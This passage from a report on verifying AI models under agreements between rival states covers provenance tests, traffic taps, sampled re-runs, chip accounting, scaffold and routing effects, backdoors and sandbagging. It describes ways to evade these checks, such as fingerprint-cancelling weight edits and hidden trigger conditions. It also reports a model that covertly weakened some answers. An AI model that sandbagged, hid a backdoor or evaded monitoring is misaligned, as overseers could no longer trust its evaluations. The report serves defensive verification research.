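Sometimes the verifier already trusts one checkpoint, perhaps because she evaluated it, and wants to know how much the model has changed since. A record of every later update gives her an upper limit. For the simple training rule above, the distance between the trusted checkpoint $W_c$ and the current weights $W_T$ is at most the sum of the steps in between:

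$$\|W_T-W_c\|\le\sum_{t=c}^{T-1}\eta_t\|g_t\|.$$

If the settings cap the length of every gradient at 1 and the learning rate is 0.00001, then 2,000 steps can move the weights by no more than 0.02. Training methods that rescale the gradient need a different limit for each step, but the verifier adds up the limits in the same way.

She can also estimate the distance directly from Liu and Sharma's compressed matrices, if the state lets her see them. When the compression keeps 41 of 4,096 columns, it retains about 1% of the squared distance on average, so the true distance is roughly ten times the compressed one. This works for ordinary training, but a state that knows the compression matrix could choose changes that mostly cancel out when compressed, making the estimate far too small.

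Liu and Sharma tried such an attack on their 100-million-parameter model. They adjusted the weights to change the model's behaviour on a few chosen texts while keeping the fingerprint as close as possible to the original. Every altered model they report still had a detectably different fingerprint, and the closer the match, the harder it was to change behaviour on the chosen texts without affecting the rest. This is reassuring if the agreement requires an exact match, but if it permits some difference, the verifier would have to tell a permitted change from an attack of this kind.

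The parties can also restrict where the changes occur. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), the trainer freezes the original model and trains only a small adapter. A proof for each step ties the hash before the step to the hash after it and shows that the data came from a committed list. The proofs combine into one that covers every step from the starting model to the finished one.

A small edit can have large effects, as the trigger experiment showed, so a limit on distance mainly helps the parties decide when a model needs testing again.

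### Testing whether one model descends from another

If the state kept no record, or the verifier doubts it, she can look for signs of ancestry in the models. *Independence Tests for Language Models*, presented at ICML in 2025, compares the weights of two models to test whether their training started from separate random numbers.

The test uses the fact that the order of units inside a layer is arbitrary. If two models started separately, unit 5 in one has no special connection with unit 5 in the other, so shuffling one model's units shouldn't make the pair look less alike. If one model descends from the other, the units still line up, and shuffling destroys the match. If the verifier shuffles one model 99 times and the unshuffled pair is more alike than any shuffled pair, that result would occur by chance once in a hundred times for unrelated models. In experiments on 21 open models, the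 test identified every related pair.

A developer can defeat the simple version by reordering the model's units. The researchers devised a second test that first matches up units that respond similarly to the same text, but it lacks the simple version's exact error rate. Either test requires access to both models' weights or internal activations, so two rival states would have to run it on a machine they both trusted.

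*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a test that needs only a model's responses. Language models memorize examples from late in training better than early ones. If a suspect model predicts another model's late training examples better than its early ones, it was probably derived from that model. The tester has to know the order of the training data, which a proof-of-learning record contains.

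In July 2025 a dispute over Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE model showed how hard it is to establish a model's origin without training records. A group calling itself HonestAGI claimed on GitHub that Huawei had built the model by further training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B instead of training it from scratch. The group had measured how widely the weights in the attention mechanism (the part that relates tokens to one another) varied in each layer of the two models. The two series of measurements had a correlation of 0.927, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

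Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied this, saying that it had not continued training another company's model, had trained its own on Huawei's Ascend chips, and had followed the licences of the open-source code it used. Defenders of Huawei added that the same measure gives high correlations for models with no known common origin. An anonymous author who claimed to work at the lab then alleged that the team had based other Pangu models on Qwen. Outsiders could not confirm the author's identity.

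A correlation of 0.927 is weak evidence on its own, because models with similar designs may show the same trend from their first layer to their last. Interpreting it requires measuring how often unrelated models reach that figure, and the shuffling test provides a comparison of this kind. Huawei could also have given a trusted examiner its starting weights and a few early segments of training to re-run. As far as outsiders know, it has not done so, and the dispute remains unresolved.

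A treaty inspector would usually hope for the opposite answer, that the submitted model descends from a committed checkpoint of the declared run. These tests could expose a small model that the state had trained separately, but not a strong model that it had weakened by fine-tuning, because the weakened model still descends from the checkpoint.

### After pre-training

Pre-training, the long phase in which a model learns from a very large body of text, uses much of the computing and is the easiest phase to recognise. Later phases, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, can change the model's abilities with far less computing. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and training reinforces the successful attempts.

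DeepSeek reported in *Nature* in September 2025 that turning its base model into the reasoning model R1 cost about $294,000, or about 5% of the roughly $6 million spent on the base model. R1 solved about 80% of a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with about 39% for DeepSeek's chat model built on the same base. Other developers spend a larger share on reinforcement learning, but R1 shows how much a small amount of further training can improve a model.

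A random sample drawn evenly from the whole record would probably miss such a phase. If the last 1,000 of 100,000 steps are fine-tuning, they make up ten of the 1,000 segments, and 20 random re-runs would include at least one of them only 18% of the time. The verifier should therefore treat each phase separately. Re-running all ten fine-tuning segments would take about 1% of the total compute if the steps are of similar size.

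Reinforcement learning is harder to re-run than pre-training because the model produces its own training data. The record has to include the model's attempts, the random seeds used to generate them, and their scores. The verifier then checks that the checkpoint named in the record produced the attempts, that the scoring program gave those scores, and that the update followed from the attempts and scores. She can check the attempts with the same methods that link an evaluation's answers to a model. If the tasks involve outside tools or websites, the record must also include their responses, since these may differ later.

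Even a complete and honest record covers only the training that produced the submitted model. A state could copy a checkpoint from partway through that training to another data centre and train the copy to plan cyberattacks. Baker and colleagues suggest looking for such undeclared work by measuring the electricity that AI chips use and checking whether the declared runs account for all of it. If the extra training needs only 5% as much computing as the declared run, measurements with a 10% margin of error would not reveal it.

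## Linking the committed model to what is deployed

Even if the verifier has tested the right model and traced it to the declared training run, the result applies only to the model as it was on the day of the test. The tested party can still fine-tune or compress the model, re-route requests or add tools, and usually has ordinary reasons for doing so. Abraham and Bucknall also list changes to the computing allowed for each answer and switches to a different model partway through a chatbot conversation.

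A hash of the weights would reveal only some of these changes, and public documents reveal few of the others. Eight of the nine developers in Abraham and Bucknall's audit published release notes, but only four documented changes in how an existing version behaved. Seven of the nine ran a chatbot, and none of them disclosed which dated version it was using. An inspector from a rival state could expect to learn even less from documents, so she needs evidence from the machines that run the model.

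### Recording the traffic

Cankaya's design for rival states collects this evidence from the cables. A network tap is a device that copies the traffic passing through a cable. Stock exchanges already use such equipment to keep records for regulators, and Deutsche Börse's Frankfurt system used 60 devices for this. Cankaya would put taps on the cables that connect a group of AI servers to the outside world:

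1. The two states agree on a boundary around a group of servers. If the servers only answer requests, a few hundred chips can form a group. Inspectors check that every data cable crossing the boundary has a tap.
2. The tap hashes the traffic in small batches as it passes and sends out only the hashes. It doesn't interpret the contents, and nobody can reprogram it.
3. An optical splitter divides the light that carries the hashes, so the tested state and the verifier receive the same signal. The tested state recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the tap is leaking nothing else.
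4. The tested state stores the traffic. It also writes a list, called the manifest, of what each stretch of hashes contains, such as a prompt and its answer.
5. Days or months later, the verifier picks hashes at random. She sends her choice over a one-way link into a closed room in the tested state's data centre.
6. The tested state enters the traffic behind those hashes and the settings it used. Computers in the room check the traffic against the hashes, reassemble the prompt and the answer, and run the declared model again.
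7. The room releases a result in a form that both states agreed beforehand. If nothing is wrong, this can be just the list of hashes checked.

The re-run in step 6 links the committed model to deployment. If the weights loaded in the room match the commitment from the evaluation and the re-run reproduces the recorded answer, the evaluated model produced an answer that a real user received.

Neither state has to trust the other's chips. The room holds at least three sets of computers, one trusted by each state and one by a third party. They process the same inputs separately, and a result leaves the room only if their outputs match. The parts that both states must trust are simple enough to inspect. A splitter, for example, can be made of fused glass fibres, which an inspector can examine under a microscope.

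Re-running a large model takes powerful chips, which are too complex for either state to trust fully. Cankaya would therefore give the powerful chip only the inputs and keep the recorded answer on a small, simple computer that compares the two answers. A compromised chip could not fake a match because it would have no access to the recorded answer.

The check can fail in three ways. If the state cannot produce traffic that matches a hash, it fails the check outright. If the re-run gives a different answer, the state may have lied about the model or its settings, or the equipment may have malfunctioned, so the two sides investigate. If the sets of computers disagree with one another, the room releases nothing and the disagreement needs investigating. A device could be rigged to cause such faults, and each fault would leak one bit of information, so the states would have to agree on how many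 to tolerate.

An exact re-run requires a record of the chip type, the weights, the software versions, how the state divided the work among chips, and how many requests the service processed together. Only the number of requests processed together changes while the service is running, so the extra record is small. Cankaya has demonstrated this kind of re-run on Qwen3 4B, a small open model, using software not built for speed.

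No one has built the complete system. Cankaya wants it to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, but the cost depends on how much traffic crosses the boundary of a real AI data centre, which the draft lists as an open question. Engineers also have yet to show that splitters work on the fastest links inside such a centre, which matters most for monitoring training.

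### Fixing the record before choosing the sample

As with any sampled re-computation, the verifier must have the hashes before she chooses which answers to check. Otherwise the state could run each chosen prompt through the approved model and submit the new answer in place of the original.

This order also prevents the state from treating test questions differently. The service receives only ordinary requests from its own users, and the verifier may pick any of them to check later. The state can't know which answers will be checked, so every answer from a forbidden model carries some risk of detection.

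She has to sample from all the recorded traffic, including anything the manifest labels as file transfers or maintenance. Otherwise the state could hide forbidden conversations under a label she never checks. The computers in the closed room can check whether the traffic is labeled correctly because they have access to its contents.

Choosing later also lets the verifier re-examine old records with better software, so a cheating state has to guess what future software will detect. This works only while the state keeps the traffic records. Cankaya uses the example of 200,000 chips handling about 17 billion requests a day. If each request and its answer took 10 kilobytes, a year of records would fill about 62 petabytes. An agreement would have to set a minimum storage period and treat early deletion as a failed check.

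### How many answers to sample

By the formula given earlier for sampled re-runs, if one answer in a thousand comes from a model other than the approved one, the chance that 3,000 randomly chosen answers include at least one of these is

$$1-(1-0.001)^{3000}\approx 95\%.$$

For a 95% chance in general, the verifier needs a sample of about three divided by the share she wants to detect. Cankaya's figures show how quickly small samples lose their value:

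| Answers checked | Chance of catching a 1% share | Chance of catching a 0.1% share | Largest share that could escape with 5% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% | 2.95% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% | 0.99% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63.2% | 0.30% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95.0% | 0.10% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | over 99.9% | 0.03% |

If a re-run exposes a false answer only half the time, she needs about 6,000 checks instead of 3,000.

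Checking 3,000 answers a day would take little computing. Cankaya calculates that with zkLLM, the slow proof system from 2024, one graphics processor could prove about 108 answers a day from a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, 28 of the 200,000 chips would be enough. Checking a service that runs the ordinary floating-point model would require re-computation instead of proofs.

But one answer in a thousand at this scale is 17 million answers a day, far more than a secret cyber programme would need. If the state used a forbidden model for only 1,000 requests a day, a daily sample of 3,000 would have about a 0.02% chance of including one of them. Over a year of daily checks, the chance would rise to only about 6%.

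The verifier can improve her odds by sampling each group of servers separately. If the group that serves a cyber agency handles 100,000 requests a day, those 1,000 requests make up 1% of its traffic, and 300 samples give a 95% chance of catching one. If she doesn't know which group serves the agency, she can take 300 samples from every group. With 256 chips in a group, she would need about 234,000 samples a day, which is only about one request in 70,000.

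The state could respond by spreading the forbidden requests across all the groups. It would then have to load the forbidden model into each group, and the weights would normally have to pass through the taps. The state could avoid this by loading the model before the inspectors installed the taps.

To rule that out, Cankaya suggests filling the servers' memory with random data, which leaves no room for hidden weights, and then requesting pieces of it at unpredictable moments. Filling the working memory of a whole group would take tens of minutes, and filling its disks would take hours. The pieces must also come back quickly enough to show that the server did not fetch them from another machine. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that such timing can distinguish one server's memory from its neighbour's.

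### What sampling cannot see

The verifier can sample only what the taps have recorded, so she learns nothing about a model that the state runs in a building without taps, no matter how many answers she checks.

Data could also leave a monitored site without passing through a tap. A server could send it out through radio signals, sound or variations in power use, or somebody could carry out a disk. Cankaya would have guards and sensors watch for this and use shielding, electrical filters and deliberate noise to block or mask hidden signals. In the draft, Cankaya judges it much more achievable to keep such signals below kilobits per second than to eliminate them.

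A limit of one kilobit per second would stop the state from secretly copying a large model, since 2 TB would take about 500 years. But the same channel could carry about 59 tokens of text per second, or 5 million a day, since 17 bits can identify any token in a vocabulary of 131,000. That would be more than enough for plans for cyberattacks, if the state could also get the prompts in and find spare chips to run the model.

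### Accounting for chips

The main proposed remedy targets spare chips. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking AI chips instead of searching for secret data centres. They argue that hidden sites may be hard to find, that training can increasingly spread across many small sites, and that the chip supply is easier to watch because few companies make AI chips.

In the simpler version of location verification, inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. In a more technical version, each chip proves roughly where it is by answering signals from servers in known places. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within a thousandth of a second cannot be more than 150 km away. However, if the state extracts the chip's private key, another device can answer in its place.

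The state also keeps a register of what its chips did and when. The verifier checks the register, partly by re-running some of the declared work, and assesses whether the unaccounted chip-hours would be enough for a violation. For example, a site with 10,000 chips provides 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the verifier can account for 95% of them, the remaining 360,000 are less than 1% of what a training run on 20,000 chips for three months would use, so the state could hardly hide a run of that size in one month's unaccounted chip-hours.

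It could hide a running model much more easily. The same remainder equals 500 chips working full time, enough to run 20 copies of a 2 TB model at 25 H100s each, the minimum given earlier. Accounting for chips is therefore much better at ruling out secret training than secret use of a model the state already has.

Exempting small sites would leave a similar gap. If sites with fewer than 1,000 chips were exempt, each could run almost 40 copies. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres because of distributed training, and hidden copies are another reason to do so. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to uses that involve thousands of chips for several months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller activities. A few secret copies of a model would fall below that scale.

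### Keeping track of every copy

The other remedy is to keep the weights from leaving known sites. Scher and Thiergart point out that many rules work only if the verifier knows about every running copy of a model. They suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside one data centre and monitoring that centre closely.

One proposal for limiting training could help here. Inspectors would allow a block of, say, 128 chips to exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with anything outside. The outside connection would be fast enough for text but too slow for the data that chips exchange during training. It would also make copying weights out of the block slower. At one megabit per second, copying 2 TB would take about six months.

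Most security of this kind protects an owner against thieves, but a treaty inspection has to guard against the owner. The tested state could have copied the weights before monitoring began, perhaps from the data centre where it trained the model. Monitoring would therefore have to start during training and cover every checkpoint. If the model already exists when the states sign, no later measure can rule out a copy on another disk. Scher and Thiergart recommend whistleblower programmes and staff interviews for detecting many kinds of violation, and these could also help uncover a hidden copy.

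Companies also keep copies in commercial use without hiding them. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, but Abraham and Bucknall found that Amazon's cloud service listed the model until 10 September, 143 days later.

### When a changed model needs a new test

Even if the verifier can detect a change, the parties need a rule for deciding which changes require a new evaluation. One of the more detailed sets of rules is the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter covers the most capable models, which the law treats as a possible "systemic risk".

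The Code's glossary treats a single model as something that can exist in several versions at once, which may differ in their fine-tuning, their tools or their safeguards. When a company assesses risk, "model" normally covers all the versions that together create the risk. These include the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and widely used versions. When the Code compares two models, "model" means a single version.

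A company that signs the Code must assess a model fully before release, and again if it has reasonable grounds to believe its case for the model's safety has been "materially undermined". The Code's examples of possible causes include further training, new tools and more computing per answer. If the company makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model. Companies must also run lighter tests at trigger points they choose, and must normally update the report on their most capable models every six months.

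The Code defines a "similar model" as one assumed to have "materially similar capabilities, propensities, and affordances", meaning roughly what it can do, what it tends to do, and what its tools and setting allow. A stricter category, "similarly safe or safer", excuses a company from hiring outside evaluators and from some other duties. To qualify, the model must score no higher than an already accepted model on every light test, apart from negligible error. The company must also foresee no materially different way the model could cause harm, and know of no difference in design, tools or safeguards likely to increase the risk materially.

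The company makes these judgements itself, at least at first. This is workable where a regulator can demand documents and punish a false claim, but a rival state would want to run the comparison on hardware it trusts.

Under EU law, a fine-tuned model can be legally the same model and still need a new assessment. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain which companies have duties under the EU AI Act. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the guidelines with an earlier version, nothing the original developer does to a model after the large pre-training run, including fine-tuning, creates a new model. Only another company's modifications can do that, if they use enough computing. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* adds that the developer's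 duties continue through changes made after release.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as signed in September 2025, requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Large developers must explain in their safety frameworks how they decide that a modification is substantial. This duty to publish is weaker than the EU Code's requirement to repeat the assessment.

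### An exact match or a limit on change

If two rival states required every running copy to match the evaluated model's hash, each update to the weights would need a new evaluation. The EU Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. If a state updated its model every week, evaluators would be working on about four versions at once, and each update would wait about a month before it could be deployed.

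The alternative is an agreed limit on change, which would have to cover behaviour as well as weights. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running AI systems safely, proposes a simple measure:

$$D=\Pr_{x\sim\mathcal D}\big[g_{t}(x)\neq g_{t+1}(x)\big].$$

Here $x$ is a request drawn from an agreed set $\mathcal D$, and $g_t(x)$ is the type of outcome version $t$ produces, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. If 30 of 2,000 test requests get a different type of outcome after an update, $D$ is 1.5%.

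*RADE* notes that this measure misses changes in the content of an answer. If the old version gave a useless attack plan and the new one gives a plan that works, both count as answers and $D$ stays the same. An agreement that caps a dangerous ability would therefore also have to limit the score on tests of that ability.

The measure also compares each version only with the previous one. Ten updates that each change 2% of outcomes could together change up to 20% without any of them exceeding a 3% limit. The parties should compare each update with the last version that went through a full evaluation. The EU Code similarly requires a model used for comparison to have passed a full assessment itself, unless it was on the market before the Code appeared.

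Abraham and Bucknall propose matching the response to the type of change. A marked rise in ability, a significant change in what the model refuses, or a new dangerous ability would require a full evaluation. A measurable drift in behaviour would require updated documents. A new system prompt, filter or routing rule would require only a log entry. Their thresholds are only illustrative.

The states could combine both approaches. The approved list would contain hashes, and Cankaya's taps and samples would be used to check that nothing else was running. For each update, the state would commit to the new weights, and the computers in the closed room would run the old and new versions on a short set of tests. If the differences stayed within the limit, the new hash would be added to the list. Otherwise, the old version would stay in use until the evaluators finished a full test.

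Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that, under their proposal, a state could still train its model to stay within the limit on the short tests while changing it in other ways. Private tests that change each time would make this harder. Full evaluations at fixed intervals, even when every update had passed the short tests, would limit how long such a change could go unnoticed.

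## What identical weights leave open

Even if the hashes match, the training record holds up, and every sampled answer comes from the evaluated weights, the evaluation could still miss much of what the state can do with those weights. The state may run them with better software or more computing power than the inspectors used. A service may have passed the inspectors' questions to another model. The weights may also contain an ability the test never brought out.

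### Two scores for one model on the same day

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. Players have to work out the rules without instructions, and people can solve all of the games. In September 2026 the foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two different scaffolds. The best score was 62.7% with one and 99.9% with the other.

The Standard scaffold treats every developer's models alike, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses a long history into a summary. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before it acts:

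| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

More reasoning effort usually raised the score with the Standard scaffold but hardly affected it with the Provider Adapter. With the Provider Adapter and no reasoning, Astra beat its best Standard score by 34 points. If an agreement had forbidden any model that scored above 80%, inspectors who used only the Standard scaffold would have approved Astra.

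Memory probably explains much of the gap. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported a similar experiment with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official scaffold discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game again at every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra also suggest that memory helps.

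Comparing scores from different scaffolds can also make progress look faster than it was. News coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's earlier 7.8%, which came from the Standard scaffold. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet published this comparison without mentioning the difference in scaffolds. Inspectors who changed scaffolds between two visits could make the same mistake about a state's models.

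### How much the scaffold matters on other tests

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs for models to fix, Epoch AI found that switching the scaffold changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and the score of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model, by up to 15. Epoch AI considers the scaffold the biggest single influence on scores in such tests and thinks it matters most for weaker models.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested that last idea and found no reliable pattern. It ran five models with three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that involve web browsing and reading files. The largest gap between scaffolds, 28 points on the harder tasks, was for Claude Opus 4.7, the most capable of the three Anthropic models tested. GPT-5.5's gap on those tasks was 6 points.

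The 28-point gap excludes attempts that a software fault spoiled. If those count as failures, the gap falls to 14 points. The simplest scaffold also had different tools from the others, which may explain some of the gap. This is one independent researcher's work, but it is enough to make an inspector doubt that the problem will disappear as models improve.

A state has reason to give inspectors a plain scaffold and keep its best one for its own agencies. Starace notes that METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models it tested and treats its results as lower bounds. A government that depends on a model could spend years tuning its scaffold.

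### Tools, computing and repeated attempts

When ARC Prize gave Astra a place to run code, the model wrote a maze solver and planning programs for the games. ARC Prize says results from this set-up describe the model and its tools together.

The computer that runs those tools matters as well. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) tested one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of computer tasks for agents, under six resource settings. The model scored 6 points higher with no resource cap than with strict limits. Part of the gain came from fewer crashes. With generous limits, the model could also install large software packages and run memory-intensive tests.

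Sampling settings such as temperature seem to matter less on simple question-and-answer benchmarks. Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for an open model on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that chance could produce.

The number of attempts can matter far more. If a model completes a task in 5% of independent attempts, its chance of at least one success in 50 is about 92%. An inspector who made five attempts would probably see only failures. A state can keep trying if failed attempts have few consequences for it, for example when it is looking for a flaw in a copy of its target's software.

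The settings an evaluator requests may also fail to reach the model. One hosting service in Epoch AI's tests did not receive the reasoning effort the evaluators had chosen, so the model performed the same at all three levels. An inspector could therefore record "high effort" in good faith when the model had run at a different setting.

### Services that send requests to another model

A service can also choose a different model for each request. Many do this openly, to save money or to keep users away from dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router, a program that sends each ChatGPT request to a fast model or a slower reasoning model depending on the type of conversation, its difficulty and the tools it needs. Once users reach their usage limits, smaller models answer instead. Developers who request "GPT-5" through OpenAI's programming interface get only the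 reasoning model, so evaluators who test "GPT-5" there are testing a different system from the one in ChatGPT.

In September 2025 OpenAI began testing a router that sends individual messages from emotional or sensitive conversations to another model. In a statement Willison reproduced, the head of ChatGPT said that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked.

Safety routing has since spread to subjects that a treaty would probably cover. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automated monitors send high-risk cybersecurity requests for GPT-5.3-Codex, a 2026 coding model, to the less capable GPT-5.2. Users OpenAI has verified can keep using GPT-5.3-Codex.

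Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, showed how this affects independent tests. Its classifiers flagged prompts about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI engineering. In Anthropic's own apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 then answered instead. Through the programming interface, the service refused unless the customer had arranged for Opus 4.8 to take over. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports what testers found:

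- Opus 4.8 took over on about 8% of the tasks that Artificial Analysis ran.
- Vals AI, a testing company, saw refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions.
- On GPQA Diamond, Vals AI's score was 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures.
- Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, recorded each switch in a separate log and not in the answer.

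Neither GPQA score measures Fable 5's own ability. The higher one includes another model's answers, and the lower one counts questions that Fable 5 never got to answer.

At its launch, Fable 5 also deliberately weakened its answers to some requests about developing advanced AI, without telling the user. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic had disclosed this in its 319-page system card and expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After researchers protested, the company apologised and said it would make the restriction visible. In a statement that Willison quotes, it explained that users can probe visible safeguards, while invisible ones can be narrower and quicker to release. A state could use a similar hidden restriction to weaken a model's answers to inspectors.

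Routing to another model complicates a long test even when it is visible. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the classifiers also check files and search results, so a document can trigger a switch that the user's messages would not. In Anthropic's apps, the less capable model then handles the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. If this happened early in a simulated attack, most of the results would come from the wrong model. The replacement model can also change. By August 2026, Anthropic was sending flagged biology requests for Fable 5 to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8.

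A test through a public interface therefore measures what an ordinary customer can get. A state's cyber agency would be more like one of OpenAI's verified users, with the filters relaxed or switched off. To learn what that agency can do, inspectors need the least restricted access that any user has, along with evidence of which model gave each answer. OpenAI says its request logs show when another model has responded, but Abraham and Bucknall found no provider that disclosed the routing in its responses. Inspectors would have to confirm any such disclosure by re-computation or in an enclave.

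### Abilities that appear only under some conditions

A developer can also train a model to perform poorly on a task unless its input meets a particular condition. The weights are the same during evaluation and deployment, so every identity check passes.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest trainer can give any model a backdoor that testers cannot detect by sending inputs and reading outputs. The proof assumes that nobody can forge digital signatures and that testers have only a realistic amount of computing power.

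"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" also proves a more worrying result for a narrower case, learning over random features, in which the trainer draws part of the model at random and fits only the rest to the data. Here a tester cannot detect the backdoor even with the weights and the training data. The result holds even when the trainer uses an agreed algorithm on agreed data and controls only the random numbers. Re-running the training would find nothing wrong, because the trainer followed the procedure. An agreement could have the verifier supply the random numbers instead.

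Both results concern supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and mainly classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. As far as the published work shows, nobody has extended the second result to the way developers train large language models. Still, inspectors cannot count on finding all hidden conditions by questioning the model, so they need methods that work without finding them.

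### Letting the verifier fine-tune the model

One such method is to train the model a little during the test to bring out abilities it is not showing. Hiding an ability during a test is called sandbagging. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tried this method in a contest between two teams from the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic.

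One team prepared five versions of Llama-3.3-70B, an open Meta model. Two deliberately underperformed, and the other three had harmless oddities meant to attract suspicion. The testers first had 160 person-hours to question the models and examine their internal activations. They classified one of the five correctly and wrongly concluded that all three honest models were deliberately underperforming.

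The testers then got another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both underperforming models. But it also raised the scores of some honest models, so the testers still classified only two of the five correctly.

This confusion matters less than it seems for a cap on a dangerous ability. If one example is enough to make a model good at a forbidden task, the state can supply that example as easily as the inspectors can. The agreement could therefore limit the model's score after fine-tuning, and inspectors would not have to prove that anyone had hidden anything.

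The evidence is still limited. Taylor and colleagues warn that their underperforming models may be easier to unlock than others, and they tested only tasks with clear right answers. Training on examples from other tasks did not work, so inspectors would need a correct demonstration of the dangerous task itself, such as a complete attack on a network, and would have to keep the tested state from learning from it. The state would have to let a rival's inspectors change a copy of its weights. An enclave might protect both sides, but the Gemini pilot only ran prompts through a finished model.

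### Looking at real use

The other main response is to sample the system's everyday work. A state that hides an ability behind a condition has to meet that condition whenever it uses the ability, so the recorded traffic will show the condition being met and the ability being used.

Re-running a sampled answer would not reveal the deception, because the approved weights did produce that answer. The computers in the closed room would also have to grade the answer and compare it with the evaluation results. If the model failed every attack-planning question in the test but planned a working attack for an agency, the test had missed that ability. Inspectors could also build their next test from sampled requests, changing only the task, so that conditions present in real use would also be present in the test.

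Nobody has demonstrated this between states, and it depends on network taps that exist only as a design. Rare uses would be hard to catch here too, because the grading program would need to recognise a dangerous answer among billions of ordinary ones. Every false alarm would expose a genuine secret to investigation.

### What the evaluation record should contain

The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that a network of government evaluators from nine countries and the European Union agrees that evaluation reports should describe methods and choices clearly enough for others to repeat the work. The network has not settled how to test whole systems as opposed to models.

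For an agreement between states, the record should include the hashes of the weights and the other committed files, plus:

- **Scaffold:** the exact version of its code, its prompts, and what the model can remember between steps. Epoch AI has said that it plans to tie each of its own runs to an exact code version.
- **Tools:** each tool and its version, the documents the model could search, and any internet access.
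- **Effort:** the reasoning setting, the maximum length of an answer, and a check that the service applied both.
- **Sampling:** the temperature, the random seeds, the number of attempts at each task, and whether the score is the average or the best result.
- **Computing:** the processors and memory guaranteed to each task, the point at which the system stops a program, and the time limit. Anthropic recommends stating the guarantee and the stopping point separately.
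- **Routing and filters:** the model that answered each question, the filters in force, and the type of account that the inspectors used.
- **Attempts to bring out abilities:** the prompts the inspectors tried, any fine-tuning examples, and the scores before and after.
- **Scoring:** the grading program or people, and the treatment of refusals, crashes and unfinished answers.
- **Transcripts:** every prompt, tool result and answer with its date, including abandoned runs.

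Some of these items are secret, such as the state's own scaffold and the inspectors' questions. The shared record can contain salted hashes of those items, and the owner would reveal the originals only in a dispute.

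## Arrangements between rival states

A company that shows its model to an outside evaluator usually answers to courts and regulators that can punish fraud. But a state under inspection controls the buildings and staff, and may make its own chips. Cankaya assumes the worst case, in which each government acts together with all the companies in its country. In this case, the tested side tries to break the rules unnoticed, and the verifying side tries to use the inspection to steal weights, code and training data.

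Showing inspectors more also gives them more information they could steal, which Harack and colleagues call the transparency-security tradeoff. They plan for difficult conditions, assuming that states can train large models across many small sites, that better algorithms may quickly get far more out of the same chips, that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover that work too.

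### How inspectors could recognise a nuclear warhead

Arms-control researchers have worked on a similar problem since the 1980s. Treaties between the United States and Russia have counted warheads indirectly, through the missiles, submarines and bombers that carry them. A treaty that covered stored warheads would need a way to tell real ones from fakes, since a state that wanted to keep its weapons could hand over imitations for dismantling. Inspectors can't open a warhead to check, because its design is secret.

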